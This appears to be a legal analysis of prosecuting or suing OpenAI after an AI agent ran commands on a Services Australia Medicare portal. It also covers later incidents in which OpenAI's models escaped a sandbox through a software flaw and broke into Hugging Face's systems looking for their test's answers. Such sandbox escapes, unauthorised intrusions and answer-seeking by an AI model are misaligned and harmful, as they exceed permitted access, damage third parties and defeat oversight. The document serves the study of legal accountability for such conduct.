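Section 16.1 requires the Attorney-General's written consent to prosecute when the conduct took place wholly in a foreign country and the accused is neither an Australian citizen nor a company incorporated in Australia. OpenAI is a foreign company, so whether consent is needed depends on where the conduct occurred. Under section 16.2, conduct counts as having occurred partly in Australia if a person sends an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia, or causes one to be sent. The agent reached the portal by sending it commands over the internet. If OpenAI caused the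 access, it is difficult to see how it did not also cause those commands to be sent, and in that case the prosecutor does not need consent.

OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the relevant conduct was starting a training exercise, which happened entirely in California. That argument is weaker, but a prosecutor would be wise to get consent anyway, since a mistake about whether it was needed could invalidate the proceedings. The Code allows police to lay a charge before consent is given.

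Asking the Attorney-General for consent to prosecute would give a politician a formal veto. Any decision would look awkward, because the government promised consequences but has also dealt with OpenAI over its plans for an Australian office. Publishing the reasons would help, whichever way the decision went.

### Getting the evidence from California

Before the portal breach became public, Sparke Helmore warned that collecting evidence across borders would be difficult and could be slow. The prosecutor would most need OpenAI's internal messages, instructions and logs from before and during the run.

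Voluntary cooperation would be the quickest way to get the records. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", according to Information Age, and Albanese later called the company "constructive and open". But OpenAI may be less willing to hand over messages that could convict it than technical details that help an agency repair its server. It would also choose what to disclose. Its accounts of the credentials have already conflicted, so a prosecutor should insist on the original records.

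The formal alternative is mutual legal assistance, under a treaty between Australia and the United States that has been in force since 1999. It would work roughly like this:

1. The AFP or the CDPP identifies the records it needs and explains how they relate to the suspected offence.
2. Australia's Attorney-General's Department sends a request to the US Department of Justice.
3. An American prosecutor obtains a court order or subpoena requiring OpenAI to produce the records.
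4. The records return to Australia through the two governments.

OpenAI could not refuse to hand over the records on the ground that they might incriminate it, because American law, like Australian law, gives that protection only to people, not companies. An individual engineer could still refuse to answer questions on that ground. OpenAI could withhold confidential legal advice, which might include parts of its later review if lawyers ran it, but it could not withhold the original June logs merely because it later gave them to its lawyers.

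The main drawback is delay. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), by a review group that President Obama appointed, estimated that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In the meantime, Australia could ask the United States to have the data preserved under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which both countries have joined. It should ask early, because even a company acting honestly may delete old logs to save storage.

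A faster system exists but almost certainly does not apply. An agreement between Australia and the United States under the American CLOUD Act, in force since January 2024, lets Australian agencies send certain orders directly to American technology companies. A typical use would be to get a suspected drug trafficker's emails. The agreement covers only offences with a maximum prison term of at least three years. That excludes unauthorised access to restricted data (section 478.1), which carries two years, though unauthorised modification causing impairment (section 477.2), which carries ten, would qualify.

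The agreement has two other limits that would apply even to an investigation under section 477.2. It covers data that companies hold for their users, which probably excludes OpenAI's records of its own experiments. More decisively, Australia may not use it to target American companies or people in the United States. Because the agreement was designed for cases in which the technology company is a witness, it does not suit this one, in which the company is the suspect.

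Police could also get a warrant to search OpenAI's premises in Australia, and such a warrant can authorise them to use computers there to access data stored elsewhere. This would be worth doing only if local staff could open the research team's files, which seems unlikely for an office that deals with customers and government. Copying files from a server in California this way could also annoy the American officials whose help the prosecutor would need later.

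Mutual assistance is therefore the realistic route if OpenAI will not cooperate fully. It requires a criminal investigation, so a policy review would not be enough.

### Whether there is a reasonable prospect of conviction

The CDPP applies two tests, set out in the *Prosecution Policy of the Commonwealth*. The evidence must offer a reasonable prospect of conviction, and a prosecution must be in the public interest. A case that fails the first test goes no further, however strong public feeling is.

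Besides checking that there is some evidence for each element, a prosecutor has to consider how convincing the witnesses would be, whether a court would admit the evidence, and which defences are plainly available. OpenAI could insist on a jury trial for either offence, and the High Court held in *Cheatle v The Queen* (1993) that juries must be unanimous to convict in federal cases. One unconvinced juror would therefore prevent a conviction at that trial, although the prosecutor could try again with a new jury.

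A prosecutor has good evidence or a reasonable argument for every physical element of section 478.1, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A prosecutor could not responsibly ask a jury to guess at those facts from the company's general carelessness. The fault elements of section 477.2 also lack public evidence.

On the public evidence, neither charge passes the first test, so the CDPP has good reason not to prosecute now. But this is a poor reason for the government not to involve the police, who can get a search warrant without a case that is ready for trial. They need only reasonable grounds to suspect that they will find relevant evidence. An agency that waited for proof of OpenAI's state of mind before making a referral might wait forever, because OpenAI holds that proof.

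If there really has been no referral, that is a more serious omission than the lack of charges against OpenAI, which the government's critics have mostly asked about. An investigation might find nothing incriminating, but it could preserve evidence and establish who made the decisions about internet access and safeguards.

### Whether a prosecution would be in the public interest

The second test would matter if investigators found much stronger evidence, such as a message showing that staff knew agents were breaking into outside servers and chose to continue. The policy lists many factors, including how serious the offence was, how much harm it caused, the need to deter others, the suspect's cooperation, the cost of a trial and the alternatives to one.

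The harm at the portal was limited, and there is no sign that the agent reached personal information. A trial would require foreign records, technical experts and probably witnesses from California, for an offence that carries a modest fine. OpenAI has apologised, changed its practices and appeared before Parliament. The government also has other ways to respond, including a civil claim and the regulator it plans to create.

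The best reason to hesitate is that a prosecution could discourage disclosure. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach, as Jason Kwon agreed in October. Information Age reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If the first company to tell a government about such a breach is prosecuted as a result, the next company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing. Governments would then know less about a danger they already struggle to detect.

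However, this argument would excuse almost any company that reported its own crime. OpenAI also did not disclose the breach promptly, waiting 29 days after discovering it. Cooperation can be rewarded more fairly at sentencing, when a court must take it into account. The planned duty to report incidents would also make the government less dependent on voluntary reports.

Deterrence is a reason to prosecute. Many companies run agents, and they have a commercial incentive to give them wide access and spend little on supervising them. The victim was a government agency, and the public has good reason to care about who can enter the agency's systems. Information Age quoted Kwon as saying that others might deliberately use agents to do what OpenAI's did by accident. If prosecutors ignored clear evidence of knowledge in this case, people who planned a break-in might see an advantage in claiming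 afterwards that it was an experiment in which an agent misbehaved.

A prosecution can, however, deter only conduct that people can choose to avoid. Convicting a company whose staff had knowingly let agents attack outside servers would help deter other companies. It would be much less useful to convict a company that had merely failed to imagine the problem, and the computer offences do not allow that anyway. In this case, proof that staff knowingly allowed the attacks would make a conviction both likely and worthwhile as a deterrent.

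Prosecutors must ignore any political advantage or disadvantage to the government. That rule matters here because OpenAI has offered cyber defence credits, which The Queenslander describes as funding government work. Accepting the credits would not legally prevent a prosecution, but the government should keep any discussion of them separate from the decision whether to refer the case. Otherwise people could reasonably suspect that OpenAI had bought goodwill.

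If there were strong evidence of knowledge or intention, a prosecution would be in the public interest even though the harm was small. Prosecutors would not need to consider the public interest if the evidence showed only carelessness.

### How large the fine could be

The Code states the penalties for these offences in years of imprisonment, but a company cannot be imprisoned. Section 4B of the Crimes Act converts the prison terms into fines. The maximum fine for an individual, in penalty units, is five times the maximum prison term in months. The maximum for a company is five times that amount.

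A penalty unit was worth A$330 on 19 June 2026, the date of the entry. Parliament had set that amount in November 2024, and the next automatic increase was due on 1 July 2026. Penalty increases do not apply to earlier offences, so the court would use A$330 even if it sentenced OpenAI years later.

| | Section 478.1 | Section 477.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 2 years (24 months) | 10 years (120 months) |
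| Individual: months × 5 | 120 units | 600 units |
| Individual's maximum fine | A$39,600 | A$198,000 |
| Company: individual's units × 5 | 600 units | 3,000 units |
| Company's maximum fine | A$198,000 | A$990,000 |

These maximums apply to each offence, and courts reserve them for the worst cases. A first offence with little harm, a full apology and a guilty plea would normally attract much less. If both sides agreed to have a magistrate hear the section 478.1 charge without a jury, the company's maximum would halve to A$99,000. A court could also find the offence proved without recording a conviction, if it thought the breach trivial enough or the circumstances sufficiently excusable. Convicting OpenAI of both offences would not necessarily double its punishment, because a court must avoid punishing the same conduct twice.

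The maximum fine under section 478.1 would cover less than seven hours of OpenAI's A$717,000-a-day review of past incidents, and the maximum under section 477.2 would cover about 33 hours. Walsh called OpenAI a "trillion dollar company", and neither fine would change whether it makes financial sense for a company of that size to run agents with fewer safeguards.

Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, told Information Age that such corporations "will respond to strength" and would not take taskforce investigations seriously. They may not take a fine of A$198,000 any more seriously. It is far below the maximum civil penalty for a company that seriously interferes with people's privacy, which is at least A$50 million. Parliament clearly wrote the penalties for the older computer offences with individual hackers in mind, and for them the threat of prison matters more than the fine.

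A conviction could still hurt OpenAI's sales, because government departments and banks, which it wants as customers, often ask suppliers about criminal convictions. Foreign regulators might also examine the company more closely. The judgment would give other AI companies the first authoritative ruling on when data is restricted and whether someone who starts an agent causes what it does. A guilty plea would give them less guidance, because the court would not have to decide any disputed point.

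A conviction could also let the Commonwealth recover the cost of the cleanup. Under section 21B of the Crimes Act, a court can order a convicted offender to repay the Commonwealth for losses and expenses the offence caused, and the penalty-unit limits do not apply to these orders. Because the section expressly includes expenses, the Commonwealth could avoid much of the argument over pure economic loss that makes a negligence claim uncertain. It would still need records of what the intrusion cost. If that came to several hundred thousand dollars, the repayment order could easily be larger than the fine.

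## Using American law and American courts

The Commonwealth could sue OpenAI under American law in California, where the company is based, or sue in Australia and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. American prosecutors could also bring a case. Some parts of a hacking claim are easier under American law than under Australian law, but the Commonwealth or the prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

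### The federal offence and the civil claim

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest offence, in 18 U.S.C. § 1030, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer, even just by reading a file.

A protected computer is any computer used in, or affecting, commerce or communication between American states or with other countries. It doesn't need special security, and it can be abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication. The server holding the Medicare figures very probably qualifies, because OpenAI was using the portal to train or test a model, apparently from California. OpenAI could argue that a server holding such data has little to do with American commerce.

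A first offence usually carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage. For a company, federal sentencing law generally caps the fine at US$200,000 for the one-year offence and US$500,000 for the five-year offence, or at twice the gain or loss if that is more.

The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, and its definition of a "person" is wide enough to include a foreign government. The claimant must show one of five kinds of harm. The only one that applies to the portal breach is a loss of at least US$5,000 within a year.

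That threshold is low, at about A$7,170 using Information Age's exchange rate. This equals about 72 hours of staff time at an illustrative rate of A$100 an hour. The definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so the Commonwealth would avoid the Australian argument over pure economic loss. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed salaried employees' time to count. Loss also includes the cost of restoring a system to its earlier condition, but the agency would have to pay for making the portal more secure than it was before.

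A claimant must sue under the CFAA within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so the Commonwealth would be safest filing by 18 June 2028. The Act excludes claims for negligent software design. The Commonwealth would have to prove a violation, including intentional access, though only on the balance of probabilities.

### *Van Buren* and access "without authorization"

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own valid login. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court ruled 6–3 on 3 June 2021 that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed to access the database, so his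 improper purpose did not make the search a federal crime.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*), meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a violation requires bypassing a gate that is down. The Court did not decide whether the gate must be technical or could also be a contract or policy. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought most of the opinion pointed towards technical barriers.

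The portal's published tables were open to anyone. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) notes that in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". OpenAI would want to extend that reasoning to the whole server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) emphasises that the portal was designed to let anyone download data anonymously. Anonymous visitors could request reports, but the agent also read program files and settings that the portal did not offer.

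An older case fits these facts better. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It exploited flaws in two programs that outsiders were allowed to contact, one that handled email and one that gave information about a computer's users. A federal appeals court in New York upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had not used those programs in any way related to their intended function. The portal agent similarly used a reporting interface to run commands. The Commonwealth could therefore probably prove that the access was unauthorised without having to resolve the Australian dispute over whether an access control system restricted the data.

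### Whether OpenAI or its agent did the accessing

On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a website through an AI agent. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon at a customer's request. Amazon had obtained an order in March blocking the assistant. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim.

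Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant worked through the customer's own computer. It sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions back. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

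This reasoning protected Perplexity but would probably hurt OpenAI. If an agent is a tool, its user is the one accessing the site, and OpenAI was the user at the portal. The company's connection to the server did not run through a customer's computer. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. The ruling is a limited precedent because it concerned a preliminary order, and the court did not rule on authorisation or the US$5,000 loss.

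### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Most American legal commentary concerns OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose only link to the outside was a piece of third-party software. On 9 July they found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's working systems, looking for the answers to their test, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility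 on 21 July, according to *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (Clyde & Co, 2026).

The facts of the July Hugging Face incident would help a prosecutor more in one important respect, because OpenAI had asked those models to exploit software flaws. Its staff therefore knew they were running hacking software, even if they expected it to stay in the sandbox. The June portal agent's task was to find a figure on skin medicines. But OpenAI gave that agent live internet access, whereas it had tried to cut the July models off from the internet.

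### Competing readings of "intentionally"

Lawyers largely agreed that a human hacker would have broken the law. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would have committed a crime under the CFAA, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* reached a similar view of the July conduct. Lawyers were much less sure whether a company would be liable if its software did the same. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that no court had decided how to determine intent in such a case.

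One reading is that the CFAA does not fit. The experts interviewed for *Wired* by Newman (2026), in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*, thought hacking laws seemed a poor match for AI cases because they require intent. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* states that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was more open to the possibility of a conviction but did not expect one. In an AFP report published by eNCA as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), he said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers usually call that degree of certainty knowledge rather than recklessness, and under Australia's Criminal Code it can amount to intention.

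Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, were the most optimistic about a case against the company. They pointed to a separate CFAA offence, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argued that running a capable model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless.

The weakness in this argument is that the access must still be intentional, which is the element in dispute. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Damage at the portal would also be hard to prove. The CFAA defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and one small test file may not have impaired anything.

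The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have a similar problem. In *Morris*, the defendant argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The court held that this intent was not required, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a software update allegedly damaged a customer's car, and Porsche had meant to send the update. These cases show that defendants can be liable without directing every step their software takes, but they do not help much against a company that sent its agent to read public web pages and says it never meant the agent to go further.

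American law makes it easier than Australian law does to convict a company once a prosecutor has found a guilty individual. Under a rule dating from *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a company is criminally liable if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Unlike in Australia, the prosecutor does not have to find a guilty senior manager or a bad corporate culture. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, which could help if the relevant knowledge was divided among OpenAI's researchers. But judges have been reluctant to infer intent from separate pieces of innocent knowledge, and the CFAA requires intent.

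Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, could make a federal investigation more likely. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the offence, including intent. On the public evidence, intent is undecided, as it is in Australia, and OpenAI again has the better argument.

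### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action "at this time". He gave no legal reason in the reported remarks. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) quotes him as wanting a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Two days later, according to eNCA, he called for changes to American law to address such attacks.

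That suggests he saw the problem as one for lawmakers more than for his own company's lawyers. Hugging Face also had practical reasons not to sue, since the two companies were repairing the damage together and a suit would have been expensive and uncertain. It can still sue until July 2028, when the CFAA's two-year period ends.

Because of the decision, Australia has no ruling on the July intrusion to rely on, but it may still benefit from the evidence. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Some of those documents could show what staff knew about the company's agents in May and early June.

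### California's AB 316

California law bars one defence that OpenAI might have raised in a civil case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The section applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system, and OpenAI did at least two of these things. Such defendants may not argue as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

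The law's wording covers any kind of harm, so it could apply to an intrusion, though its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking about a different danger. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

AB 316 stops OpenAI from treating the agent as a separate culprit, but it does not make the company liable for everything the agent did. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a negligence claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. The law also expressly allows defendants to raise arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could therefore argue that its staff had no reason to expect a break-in, or that Services Australia had left a serious flaw in its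 portal.

Defendants can no longer use the defence that the agent acted on its own, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care and that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. These arguments can be hard to distinguish because both rely on the agent's unexpected behaviour.

Calo told AFP that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". That will help later victims more than Australia, because the agent entered the portal about three weeks before the models attacked Hugging Face. The Commonwealth would have to rely on earlier warnings, such as the disallowed internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios of a simpler approach. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. A Californian judge might similarly infer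 carelessness from an agent running commands on a government server.

The limits on recovering purely financial loss in negligence would remain an obstacle. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover those losses in negligence. Services Australia is in a stronger position because the agent entered the agency's own server, but AB 316 does not remove the obstacle.

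A claimant could instead sue under California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. The statute has no US$5,000 minimum, and a court can also award lawyers' fees. The claimant must still show that the defendant acted knowingly. AB 316 would not remove that requirement, because a company that denies knowing about the access is disputing part of the claim rather than blaming its AI.

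### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, wrote in an article quoted by eNCA that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. But the law treats an AI agent very differently, he wrote, "at least for now".

Bills in two other states, New York's S8833 and Rhode Island's H8052, would narrow that gap by making AI developers liable in some cases without proof of fault. A similar Rhode Island proposal, S358 of 2025, would have made a developer pay for injuries to people who were not using its model if the model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The rule would have applied only if the user had neither intended the conduct nor had reason to anticipate it.

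Under a rule like that, a lawyer for Services Australia could ask whether a person who ran those commands would have committed a wrong, without needing to know what OpenAI's staff were thinking. The parties could still dispute whether investigation costs count as an injury.

Neither S8833 nor H8052 appears to have become law by early December 2026. New York's two-year legislative session ends this month, and Rhode Island elected a new legislature in November, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Even if one passed, it would probably not apply to the portal breach, because new laws usually cover only future conduct and an intrusion from California into an Australian server has no obvious connection with New York or Rhode Island.

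### Suing in California or suing at home

A California court would clearly have jurisdiction over OpenAI, and any judgment would be enforceable where the company is based. The Commonwealth's lawyers could also question engineers under oath before the trial, which is routine in American civil cases and unusual in Australian ones. In American cases each side normally pays its own lawyers, whereas in Australia the loser usually pays much of the winner's bill.

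OpenAI might ask the Californian court to send the case to Australia, where the server and many of the witnesses are. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's. But OpenAI would probably have to accept the Australian court's authority in return, which would remove one of the main obstacles to enforcing an Australian judgment later. Suing in the United States also has a diplomatic drawback, because a foreign government that does so gives up its immunity from counterclaims about the same events.

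If the Commonwealth sued in Australia, an Australian judge would decide the untested questions about duty and trespass, and the agency's staff could give evidence there. The Commonwealth could still get some evidence from California under a federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, which lets an American court order people in its district to produce documents or testify for a foreign case. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have started, but must be reasonably contemplated. Under the same decision, judges are more cautious about ordering evidence from someone who is already a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can order disclosure itself. The procedure would therefore be most useful before the Commonwealth sues, or for getting evidence from a former OpenAI employee.

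On the evidence now public, the Commonwealth should sue in Australia, because it has a reasonable case that OpenAI was careless but a weak one that it acted intentionally. If internal records showed that staff knew agents were breaking into outside servers, the CFAA claim would become much stronger, and suing in California would be worth the trouble.

### Which Australian orders a Californian court would enforce

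No treaty requires American courts to enforce Australian judgments. State law governs enforcement, and California has adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments. The Commonwealth would need a final money judgment that was enforceable in Australia. It would then file a case in California, normally within ten years. The Californian judge would not reconsider whether OpenAI had been negligent.

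OpenAI could oppose recognition of an Australian judgment on limited grounds, such as fraud, unfair procedure or a serious conflict with public policy. The most likely dispute is whether the Australian court had jurisdiction over the company. That objection would fail if OpenAI had appeared in Australia and defended the case on its merits, but the Commonwealth would have more difficulty if OpenAI had ignored the case. An Australian office would establish jurisdiction under the Californian act only if the claim arose from business done through that office, and OpenAI did not conduct its research run through that office. The American judge could still accept another basis for jurisdiction, such as the fact that the intrusion took effect in Australia.

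The Californian act excludes fines. This reflects a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A court can help collect damages because they are a debt to the injured party, like any other debt, but courts do not normally enforce another country's punishments. Australian courts treat foreign fines the same way.

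Whether a payment counts as a fine or penalty depends on its purpose, not its name. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a French court had ordered a Californian art publisher to pay €2 million for continuing to infringe copyright in photographs of Picasso's work. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not a fine or penalty under the Californian act, partly because the money went to the copyright owner and not to the state. The Commonwealth could use that reasoning to enforce a post-conviction order to repay its cleanup costs, but its case would be harder because the victim receiving the money would also be the state.

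| Australian order against OpenAI | Main purpose | Would a Californian court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence or trespass | Compensation | Probably, if the Australian court had power over OpenAI |
| Fine under the Criminal Code | Punishment | No |
| Civil penalty under the planned AI law | Punishment and deterrence | Almost certainly not |
| Repayment of cleanup costs after a conviction | Compensation, ordered in a criminal case | Undecided |
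| Order to delete copied files | Protecting confidential information | Possibly, but not under the act on money judgments |

Australia could still collect a fine from any money or property OpenAI has in Australia.
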